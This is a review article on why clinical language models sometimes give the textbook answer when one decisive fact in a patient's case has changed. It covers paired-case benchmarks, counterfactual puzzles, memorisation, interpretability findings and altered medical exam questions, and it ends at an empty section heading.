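# When clinical AI answers the familiar case instead of the patient's: memorised patterns and changed facts in medicine

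## What the failure is and how it is recognised

A clinical AI system can have the right medical knowledge and still give wrong advice when a patient's case resembles a well-known one and the system gives the answer to that case instead. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and answer a question by producing a likely reply piece by piece.

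*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called mARC, built around cases of this kind. Each question is based on a short written patient case. In one, a patient on a blood thinner is less alert than usual. Blood thinners make bleeding more likely, and a bleed inside the skull can make a person drowsy, so the familiar response is to order a CT scan of the head. But the patient also has anencephaly, a birth defect in which the brain does not form, so a bleed in the brain is impossible.

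The blood thinner is the cue, the feature that prompts a familiar answer. The default answer is to suspect a brain bleed and order a CT, which is right for the usual patient with this presentation. Anencephaly is the decisive fact, the detail that makes the default answer wrong for this patient.

Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) write out the two-step logic formally in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*. A brain bleed requires a brain, and a patient with anencephaly has no brain, so this patient cannot have a brain bleed. The blood thinner is not part of the argument and does not affect its conclusion. "On a blood thinner, so think of a bleed" is only a rule of thumb, and it does not hold when a strict rule contradicts it. The drowsiness remains unexplained, so the correct answer choice is to obtain more clinical information, starting with how long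 the patient has been like this.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got the question wrong. Its explanation treated the patient's abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) as a sign of a possible haemorrhage, but the patient had no brain and so could not have had a normal EEG. A stronger model in the follow-up by Shidara and colleagues applied the negation in the question and avoided this mistake.

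The case is artificial, since babies with anencephaly often have some brainstem and rarely live more than a few days. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet their questions in practice. The case is still a useful example because the cue, the default answer and the decisive fact can each be stated in a few words.

Many people could receive such an answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey at two US academic medical centres in which nearly two-thirds of physicians and trainees reported using language models, though that figure may not hold for doctors elsewhere. Patients can also type their symptoms into the same chatbots, with no clinician reading the reply.

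### Luchins's water jars

The Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set or attitude, occurs when a practised solution stops someone from noticing an obvious, better one. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with arithmetic problems about measuring water. For example, a volunteer might have to measure out 100 units using three unmarked jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

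*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) describes the order of the eleven problems Luchins gave his subjects. The first six can be solved only by the long method. The next two, the critical problems, can be solved by either the long method or a much shorter one. The ninth, the extinction problem, can be solved only by the short method, and the last two are critical problems again.

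*Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012) used a later version of the task. In one critical problem, the jars hold 15, 39 and 3 units and the target is 18. A practised subject works out 39 − 15 − 3 − 3, although 15 + 3 is shorter and also gives 18. Shulman reports that in one of Luchins's studies, of college freshmen, 77 per cent of solutions to the first two critical problems used the long method. Most people who skip the practice problems see the short method at once.

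Luchins believed that the amount of practice made no difference beyond the first problem. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by randomly assigning 81 undergraduates to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. With no practice, 76 per cent used the short method on both early critical problems, but after ten practice problems nobody did. On the extinction problem, where the long method gives a wrong answer, 95 per cent of the unpractised group succeeded, against 43 per cent of those who had done forty practice problems. The groups were small, about a dozen people each, and the trend on the extinction problem only just reached statistical significance. Still, Luchins seems to have been wrong, because more practice made people less flexible.

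On a critical problem, the habit only wastes effort, since the long method still gives the right amount. The case of the drowsy patient with no brain is more like the extinction problem, because the habitual answer is false. People tend to cope better with that kind of problem. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked players' eye movements and found that those who chose a familiar, decent move kept looking at it even though a better one was available elsewhere on the board. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it. A model that orders the scan has therefore made a cruder mistake than these chess experts did. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their questions measure the Einstellung effect as psychologists understand it. For language models, it is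 safest to use the term to describe a pattern of answers, without claiming that the process behind it resembles human thought.

### Why the cases come in pairs

If a model orders the CT scan, its answer could have several explanations. The model may have no usable information about anencephaly. It may recommend a CT for every drowsy patient, whether or not they take a blood thinner. Or it may have chosen the CT by chance and would choose something else on a second run.

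A single right answer is also weak evidence. A model that always picks "obtain more clinical information" would get the anencephaly question right without using any of its details, and 53 of mARC's 100 questions include such an option.

Paired cases deal with most of this. A pair consists of a control case and an altered case that differ in one or a few facts and have different right answers. For the anencephaly question, the control case would be the same drowsy patient on the same drug, but with an ordinary brain, and the right answer would be the scan. A model that gets the control case right has shown that it can handle the familiar problem. If it then gives the same answer to the altered case, it has failed to act on the decisive fact. A model that always asks for more information fails the control case and gets no credit.

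Chess experiments described in Scientific American used a similar design with human subjects. Master players had to find the quickest checkmate on a board that allowed both a famous five-move sequence and a less familiar three-move one. Once they had spotted the famous sequence, they seemed unable to find the shorter one. When the experimenters moved one bishop to rule out the famous sequence, the players found the three-move mate. Lack of skill therefore cannot explain why they missed it at first.

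*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect for a benchmark of 5,383 pairs, each with a control case and an altered case. A model shows the effect on a pair when it answers the control case correctly and gives the same answer to the altered case. Three measures use the following counts. N is the number of pairs, and C is the number in which the model answers the control case correctly. Of those C pairs, B is the number in which it also answers the altered case correctly, and T is the number in which it repeats the control's answer.

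- Control accuracy = C / N
- Pair accuracy = B / N
- Trap rate = T / C

Chen and colleagues call the same quantities baseline accuracy, robust accuracy and bias trap rate. An invented set of 100 pairs illustrates them.

| | Altered case: correct | Altered case: the control's answer | Altered case: some other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control case correct | 44 | 28 | 8 | 80 |
| Control case wrong | 9 | 4 | 7 | 20 |
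| Total | 53 | 32 | 15 | 100 |

Control accuracy is 80 per cent, roughly what an ordinary exam would report. Pair accuracy is 44 per cent. The trap rate is 35 per cent (28 of 80), meaning that in about a third of the pairs where the model got the familiar patient right, it treated the altered patient as the familiar one. In the other eight failures in the top row, the model did change its answer, but the new answer was wrong. A test made up only of altered cases would give 53 per cent, which overstates the model's performance because nine of those correct answers come from pairs in which it got the easier, familiar patient wrong.

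The trap rate can mislead on its own, because some models avoid the trap only because they never learned the familiar answer well. A weaker model might get only 40 of 100 control cases right, then wrongly give the familiar answer to the changed versions of 8 of those 40. Its trap rate is 20 per cent, which looks better than 35 per cent. But its pair accuracy cannot exceed 32 per cent, because it can have answered both cases correctly in at most 32 of the 100 pairs.

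A model can also give the control's answer by guessing. If it picks at random among five options, it will do so in about one altered case in five, so a trap rate of 20 per cent on a five-option test could be due to chance alone. With the 49 possible diagnoses in MedEinst, random guessing would produce a trap rate of about 2 per cent.

A well-made pair of cases can show that the decisive fact did not change the model's answer, but not whether the model ignored the fact or mentioned it and explained it away. Someone has to read the model's working to find out. The calculation also depends on the altered case having a different right answer, which is a medical judgement that someone has to check.

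### Four errors that look similar

Several other faults could put the same wrong CT scan on the page, and they call for different repairs.

Missing knowledge is the easiest explanation to rule out. A tester can ask the model for the fact by itself, in a fresh conversation, such as whether a person without a brain can have a brain bleed. If the model answers no but still orders the scan for the patient, it had the knowledge and did not apply it. Kim and colleagues guarded against missing knowledge when designing their test by keeping a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports that models failed repeatedly across four kinds of clinical inference, even where they had the relevant background knowledge. The paper attributes this to a deep architectural deficit that larger models alone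 will not fix. The failures do not establish such a deficit, and the better results that Shidara and colleagues report for newer models count against the strong form of the claim.

One can find hallucinations, or invented facts, by checking every factual claim in the reply against the vignette and a reference book. This check can miss a default answer, which can be wrong even when every sentence in it is true. The two errors probably occurred together on one mARC question, which involves a blood-pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 model chose to recheck the pressure and asserted that special cuffs can measure it on the forehead. No such cuffs exist. Rechecking is the normal response to a doubtful reading, and the imaginary cuff made it seem possible. To separate the errors, one could add a line to the vignette stating that the forehead is not a usable site and run the case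 again. If the model still chooses to recheck the pressure, it was defaulting to the usual response, and the invented cuff only served to justify that choice.

Sycophancy is giving way to a user's opinion. Ping and colleagues test for it by asking a medical question with no opinion attached, keeping only the trials in which the first answer is correct, and then having the user object with a false claim. Across five models, 6.99 per cent of replies to these objections gave up the correct answer, and the odds of this were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. A sycophantic model drops a correct answer because the user objects, whereas a model caught by a familiar case keeps the familiar answer when the facts have changed, even if the user expresses no opinion. Removing every opinion from the prompt and running the case again helps to distinguish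 the two. This will often be harder with real prompts, because a doctor who types "worried about a bleed" gives both a cue and an opinion.

Language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so one wrong answer may be random, and recognising this failure requires repeating the question. Kim and colleagues put each question to each model 15 times, shifting the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, a change with no clinical meaning for these patients. They count a model as confidently wrong on a question if it is right in four runs or fewer, and as undecided if it is right in five to ten. The pattern of wrong answers also helps, because random errors scatter across the options. If a model is wrong in 13 of 15 runs and orders the CT scan in 12 of those 13, chance is a poor explanation.

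## How a language model comes to prefer the familiar answer

When a model orders the CT scan run after run, it has learned something that favours that answer. The most plausible explanation starts with how developers train language models.

In training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. An algorithm then adjusts the model slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model favours whatever usually followed similar text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this training still affects a model when people use it for other tasks. They predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a common kind of text, even on tasks where frequency should make no difference.

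In one test, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to decode a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Each message can be decoded without guessing by moving the letters back. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It also did better on common versions of a task. It decoded one sentence correctly when the shift was 13 places, by far the more common cipher online, but when the shift was 12, it turned the same sentence into a fluent remark about being unprepared for the apocalypse. GPT-4 is old now, and the researchers' explanation leaves out the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The explanation is still useful because they predicted these errors from the training method alone.

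In medicine, this explanation starts with textbooks and exam questions, which describe typical patients again and again because students have to learn to recognise them. Many of these texts will mention a drowsy patient on a blood thinner and, a line or two later, a head CT, but hardly any will give that patient anencephaly. The model therefore has many chances to learn to link this description with a head CT, and perhaps none to learn how anencephaly changes the answer. Mistakes on the case with anencephaly have little effect on training because that case almost never comes up. When someone later types it in, most of its wording matches the typical case, so the typical answer is the most probable continuation.

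A model trained to predict the next word can still use rare facts. A perfect predictor would use every word of the case, and the model may well have learned elsewhere that anencephaly means having no brain. But it has to combine that fact with the drowsy patient for the first time, and the result has to outweigh a link it learned directly. This medical version of the argument is an inference. Outsiders cannot count how often the typical and altered cases appear in the training text, because developers of the leading models rarely publish it.

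### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Puzzles and school maths are easier to test than medicine, because anyone can check the answers. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that models did well and changed a rule that people take for granted. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, which has no digit 9. Adding and carrying work the same way in both, so a model that had learned the general method should do about equally well. GPT-4 and three other models did consistently worse on the changed tasks, but still beat chance on most of them. They seem to have learned some general skill, along with patterns that only worked under the usual rules.

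A model could also fail in base 9 because it does not understand base 9. Wu and colleagues checked for this with a simpler question, such as which number comes after 28. A model that answers 30 has understood the rule. Asking a medical model about anencephaly on its own is the same precaution.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built 158 pairs of short Chinese text problems, most of them at primary-school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86 per cent on the original problems and 30 per cent on the altered ones. Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 52 points. Another model graded the answers and will have made some errors, but hardly enough to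 explain so large a gap.

The altered problems had to differ from the originals in more than their numbers, because models already cope well with new numbers. This suggests that a model that gets the cars problem wrong is applying a stored method, dividing the distance by the combined speed, to a problem it doesn't fit, rather than repeating a stored figure.

A more charitable explanation is that the model treats the altered condition as a typo and answers the question it thinks the user meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a note that the problems were correct and that the model should follow them literally. o1's score on the altered problems rose from 30 to 41 per cent, but the average gap across models shrank only from 52 points to 47. Typo correction may therefore happen sometimes, but it seems to be a small part of the problem. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and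 colleagues (2025) found that models trained to write out long working before they answer often override clearly stated conditions, and named "input distrust" as one of three patterns. Some distrust is reasonable in a clinic, since patient records do contain mistakes, but a doctor who doubts an entry should ask about it rather than silently assume a different one.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) saw the same thing in *PHANTOM RECALL*, which used 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the altered versions, often confidently giving the stock solution. In five open models, roughly half of the reasoning steps were logically sound, and between a quarter and a third contained a faulty inference. These proportions are rough, because the automated grader used to produce them agreed with human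 graders only 71 per cent of the time.

### Why a near-copy can be harder than an unfamiliar case

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can solve a hard problem can also solve an easier version of it. They made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One puzzle involves 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, and proving it takes some mathematics. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they clearly can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

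For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues made a third version with the same easy logic in a new setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy near-copy | Same easy logic, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
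| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better on the reworded version than on the near-copy, by 5 to 19 points. Both versions have the same logic, so the models could often do the reasoning, but the near-copy's resemblance to the famous puzzle interfered. The reworded version has no well-known solution to compete with the right one. Human readers found elements of the original puzzle or its solution in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers to the near-copies, and in 38 of o1's.

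The smaller differences are weaker evidence, since o3's gain of five points is only about three of the 64 puzzles. Two of the tested models also wrote the reworded puzzles, and although people checked them, the wording may suit models. But all the differences are in the same direction. If the same pattern holds for medical cases, a system that does well on obscure syndromes could still fail on a textbook case with one detail changed, and a high score on hard exam questions would not rule that out.

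### Recall of a text and a learned stereotype

The familiar answer can come from two kinds of memory. A model may have memorised a particular text, such as an exam question and answer that have been online for years. Or it may have learned a stereotype of a disease, meaning the usual combination of patient, symptoms and test results, from thousands of descriptions that it could not reproduce. A model cannot have memorised a newly written vignette, but it may still answer from a stereotype that the vignette resembles.

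Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, measured recall of particular texts directly. They took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9 per cent of the real riddles correctly and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. The 100 human volunteers answered 50.5 per cent of the real riddles correctly and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones. The volunteers were mostly not misled, even though they read the same question, "How is this possible?", which hints at a trick.

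Fascendini and colleagues then gave each model the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. Remembering the text does not always lead to the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly, but Claude answered 35 per cent of the altered versions correctly and Gemini answered 86 per cent. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so such a mode does not explain the difference.

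Another way to detect memorisation is to change a text's wording and its meaning separately. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how this works for maths problems. A model that relies on memory will tend to keep its answer after a small edit that changes the meaning, and it may fail on a paraphrase. A model that works the problem out should change its answer after the edit and keep it after the paraphrase.

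Paraphrasing is much less useful against a stereotype, because a stereotype is tied to the findings rather than the wording, and a typical heart attack is still typical however it is described. Testing for a stereotype requires new pairs of cases that differ in a finding that matters. If an error disappears when a case is reworded, the model was probably recalling a text, but if it survives several rewordings, a stereotype is more likely. Removing published exam questions from the training data would help with recall but not with stereotypes.

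### Underweighting the decisive fact

A system can take some account of a decisive fact and still give the default answer. Suppose the default answer is right for nine patients of a certain kind for every one for whom it is wrong. The odds in its favour are 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. A new finding then turns up that is 100 times as likely when the default is wrong as when it is right. The odds should be divided by the strength of the finding:

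odds after the finding = odds before the finding ÷ strength of the finding

Dividing the odds of 9 to 1 by 100 gives 0.09 to 1, which is a probability of 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8 per cent, so the system should drop the default answer. A system that divides by only 3 gets odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, and keeps it. Its estimate has moved in the right direction, and its explanation might even mention the finding, but its advice has not changed.

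Starting out too confident can produce the same result. If a system begins with odds of 300 to 1 and gives the finding its full weight, it also ends at 3 to 1. A tester can't tell from the final answer which mistake occurred, and would need the system's estimates from before and after the finding. Chen and colleagues suspect that models start out too confident, and they summarise their view of larger models as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". But they also report no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

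The anencephaly case is simpler because the odds of a brain bleed drop to zero, whatever they were before. In all of these cases, the arithmetic only illustrates what underweighting means. None of these experiments shows that language models store or divide odds internally.

### Evidence from inside the models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, handled several short medical cases. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", components that tend to become active for a recognisable concept. They mapped how the features affected one another, then suppressed some of them in the original model to see whether its answer changed.

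In the main case, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one more symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances, a warning sign of a dangerous pregnancy complication called preeclampsia. The case never mentions preeclampsia, but the model's features for it became active. Their strongest input by far came from the pregnancy features, followed by the blood pressure features, and the other findings contributed less. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease were also active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

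This is fairly direct evidence that a few cues can activate a model's internal representation of a disease, which then drives the answer. The process worked well here because the patient was typical. The result was less reassuring for a 45-year-old man who had been tired and breathless for a month, with swollen ankles. The model generated a question about chest pain, partly because of features for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, although those features received only weak input from any of his symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the possible diagnoses. They conclude that it often uses many rules of thumb in parallel, some less clinically sound than others.

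Lindsey and colleagues also found that features for being unable to answer are active by default, and that recognising a familiar name suppresses them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When the researchers strongly suppressed the recognition features, the model eventually declined to answer. A familiar-looking patient might similarly make a model less likely to ask for more information, but this is a conjecture because the experiment used names rather than patients.

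The method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues have tried, and the published examples are the successes. Even in these, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) suggests why the familiar answer may be hard to remove. It compares how models internally represent whether an argument's conclusion follows and whether it is believable. The more alike these representations were in a model, the more believability biased its judgements of logic. Adjusting the model to separate them reduced this bias. A head CT for a drowsy patient on a blood thinner is a very believable conclusion, so the same confusion could contribute to the error, though the finding concerns formal logic, not medicine.

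It is also unclear how far memory and reasoning can be separated, a question that *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) treats as open. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that models memorise by building on their general computations, which continue even on examples whose wrong answers the models have memorised. If memory and reasoning use the same computations, removing a memorised answer could also damage useful reasoning.

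Lindsey and colleagues did not trace a pair of medical cases in which one fact changes the right answer. Their preeclampsia case would be a good place to start. Preeclampsia almost never appears before 20 weeks, so changing "30 weeks" to "10 weeks" would make the diagnosis very unlikely while leaving nearly every other word the same. If the pregnancy features still activated the preeclampsia features just as strongly, that would be the first direct observation of a stereotype overriding a decisive fact.

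## Famous dilemmas and exam questions with one thing changed

A tester can change one thing in a well-known medical problem and check whether a model's answer changes too, without seeing inside the model. In *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2024) did this with a famous riddle and with standard dilemmas from medical ethics.

In the riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's own son. The surgeon is his mother, which many people miss because they assume surgeons are men. The altered version states that the boy's father is the surgeon, so there is nothing to solve. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where two of the researchers work.

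In one ethics case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. The familiar advice is to override the refusal. In the altered version, the parents have already consented, so the doctors can give the blood. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

Unlike the anencephaly case, these cases require no medical knowledge. A model only has to understand one plain sentence to get them right, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the error. A model might take the statement that the parents consented for a typo, as may sometimes happen with altered maths problems, but it should then ask whether they had really agreed.

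The evidence is still limited. Soffer and colleagues describe their preprint as a report of "explorations", and they picked its few cases by hand, knowing that models often fail on altered versions of classic puzzles. These cases can show that the error happens, even in ChatGPT-o1, an early reasoning model, but not how often it happens with ordinary patients. They also don't show whether the models reproduced a particular text or relied on a learned stereotype. The riddle circulates in much the same words everywhere, so recall of a particular text could explain that mistake. Doctors and teachers tell the transfusion story in many versions, so a learned stereotype is more likely there.

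### Exam questions with the right answer removed

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They replaced each question's correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. A clinician checked the altered questions, and 68 went into the test. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, answered both versions of each question.

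| Model | Right on original (of 68) | Right on altered (of 68) | Wrong on altered | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 11 | 8.8 (2.7 to 18.9) |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 14 | 16.2 (10.8 to 29.7) |
| Model 3 | 60 | 42 | 26 | 26.5 (17.6 to 39.2) |
| Model 4 | 63 | 40 | 28 | 33.8 (24.3 to 47.3) |
| Model 5 | 58 | 33 | 35 | 36.8 (28.4 to 51.4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 39 | 38.2 (27.0 to 51.4) |

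Models 3, 4 and 5 are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but it is unclear which is which. The paper's methods section numbers them in that order. Its results section lists their falls as 23, 25 and 18 questions, but its table lists them as 18, 23 and 25. The counts in the table add up, so the labels are probably wrong.

The endpoints of the intervals are all whole multiples of 1/74, but the test had 68 questions, so Bedi and colleagues probably calculated the intervals on a slightly different set of questions. They are still a fair guide to the uncertainty in a test of this size.

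Press coverage made the models look better than they were. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reported that DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. Those numbers are how many fewer questions each model answered correctly after the questions were altered. DeepSeek got 11 of the altered questions wrong, and Llama got 39 wrong. The confusion began in the paper, whose text describes DeepSeek's six as incorrect answers.

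Unlike in the transfusion case, the patient and the medicine stay the same in this experiment. Only the list of options changes, and the familiar answer is no longer on it. A model that fails therefore can't have given the default answer, so there is no trap rate to calculate. The experiment tests whether a model can still answer correctly when the familiar answer is unavailable, which is related to the failure in this report's title case but distinct from it.

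### What else could lower the marks

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. They take a fall in marks as a sign of pattern matching. They had no human group for comparison, but people's marks fall too. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite an educational study in which students' average score dropped from 61 to 42 per cent when "None of the above" was the right answer. That fall is larger than those of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and smaller than those of the other four models. The comparison is rough because the students answered different questions, but nobody would conclude from their marks that they could not reason.

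Models may also tend to avoid such an option. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) made the same substitution in MMLU, a general 57-subject exam for language models. The score of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, fell from 66 per cent to 9 per cent. Random guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the model must have been avoiding the right option. The researchers suggest that models learn in training that "None of the others" often appears in exams but is seldom correct.

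Rewording the correct option can lower a model's accuracy even though the question requires the same knowledge. In a comparison by Tam and colleagues, a small Llama model chose the correct option 32 per cent of the time when that option was worded "None of the above" and 13 per cent of the time when it was worded "Answer not found". GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48 to 38 per cent with the same change.

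Tam and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions in which "None of the above" was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and 8 billion is small by current standards.) The better of their two training methods had these effects:

| Type of question | Before training (% right) | After training (% right) |
|---|---|---|
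| Ordinary options | 63 | 64 |
| "None of the above" is right | 29 | 58 |
| "None of the above" is wrong | 64 | 55 |

The score on ordinary questions barely changed, so the model had not learned much about the subjects. It chose "None of the above" much more often than before, sometimes wrongly. A good part of its original failure therefore came from a habit of avoiding that kind of option. The same habit could lower a model's score on any test where the right answer is to hold off on a conclusion, including the mARC questions where the right answer is to get more clinical information.

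*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) offers a related explanation, that models compare the options and pick the least bad one. Medical exams encourage this because their questions often ask for the "most likely" diagnosis or the "most appropriate" next step. If the best option is removed, the second best may still look like a reasonable answer. A clinician's check removes the worst cases, but one clinician's judgement offers little protection when several treatments are defensible.

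Results in mathematics give some support to this idea. Across 28 models, Tam and colleagues found that marks usually fell by 30 to 50 per cent when "None of the above" was the right answer, but by much less in maths, where a model can calculate the answer and then check it against the options. In business ethics, where the options have to be weighed against each other, marks fell by around half or more. Much of clinical medicine is closer to business ethics than to maths in this respect.

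Models may also rely on recognising the right answer among the options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 questions from MedQA and two similar tests, first with the answer options and then without them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. The two largest falls, of 40 and 38 points, were for MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, which Google had adapted for medicine.

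Some of that loss is unfair to the models. One question asks for "the true statement" about a type of milk tooth, which nobody could answer properly without the list of options. Another language model marked the answers, although a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49. Even so, awkward questions and strict marking alone can't easily explain a fall of 31 points. Models seem to do much better when the right answer is among the options, and the altered questions remove it while leaving several wrong ones.

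Together these explanations weaken the inference from lower marks to "pattern matching rather than reasoning", but they don't make the exam a good measure of clinical skill. DeepSeek-R1 and model 4 both got 63 of the original 68 questions right, but DeepSeek-R1 lost 6 of those marks on the altered version and model 4 lost 23. An ordinary exam would have rated them as equals. A better experiment would ask each model for its own answer before showing the options. If the model answered "reassurance" and then chose a drug from the list, the list would have caused the error, whereas if it named the drug from the start, the problem would be in its medical reasoning or knowledge.

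### Whether the models had already seen the questions

Benchmark contamination means that a model's training data includes questions from a test, sometimes with their answers. MedQA is an obvious candidate because its questions came from public websites and copies have been online for years. A contaminated model could score highly from memorised answers without being able to handle a new patient.

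But contamination does not explain the falls in marks very well. Memorising "Reassurance" as the answer would give a model an extra cue that the option was missing. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also ran their test on a university entrance exam that had never been public, so the models could not have seen its questions. On average they still lost 50 per cent of their original accuracy on it, against 57 per cent on MMLU. The gap may come partly from contamination, though the two exams also differ in subject and difficulty.

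Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly by searching a model's training data, so researchers look for signs of it in the model's behaviour. They may name a test, supply the first half of a question and ask the model to finish it word for word, or hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to restore it. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 restored the exact option in 57 per cent of MMLU questions. This is hard to do by reasoning, since a wrong option could be almost anything.

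Other methods need more information about the model. If the developer releases the model's word probabilities, researchers can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to a test in its published order than in a shuffled one. If researchers know when the training data ends, they can compare the model's scores on older and newer questions, although this works only if the newer questions are equally hard.

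Nananukul and Kejriwal tested models on medical exams differently, by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to work out the question. The two best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, produced a question that tested the same point as the original about a quarter of the time, and the weakest did so 9 per cent of the time. Contamination seemed at first to explain the results, because models that reconstructed more questions also had higher exam marks, and on average a model's accuracy was 7.4 points higher on questions it could reconstruct than on those it could not.

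Several checks made that explanation less likely. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 120 successful reconstructions in two separate runs. In both runs, it judged that 107 of them could have come from the options and ordinary textbook associations, and it found none that contained a distinctive detail of the original question. Easy questions were also easier both to reconstruct and to answer. Among models given the same question, those that could reconstruct it had no clear advantage in answering it.

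Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave the twelve models the first halves of 180 questions. The models completed them almost word for word in 10 of 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the test, and in 4 of 2,160 when it did not. The researchers interpret this as no sign of verbatim memorisation. Earlier exposure to the questions could still have helped the models, because a model can learn the answer to a question without being able to reproduce its wording. The researchers also instructed the models to write a short question without inventing patient details, which made remembered details less likely to appear.

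The 107 reconstructions from textbook associations are the most useful of these results. A model given four diagnoses can often use its learned stereotypes of those diseases to guess what sort of patient the question describes, and keeping exam questions secret would not remove those stereotypes.

### When the exam is wrong

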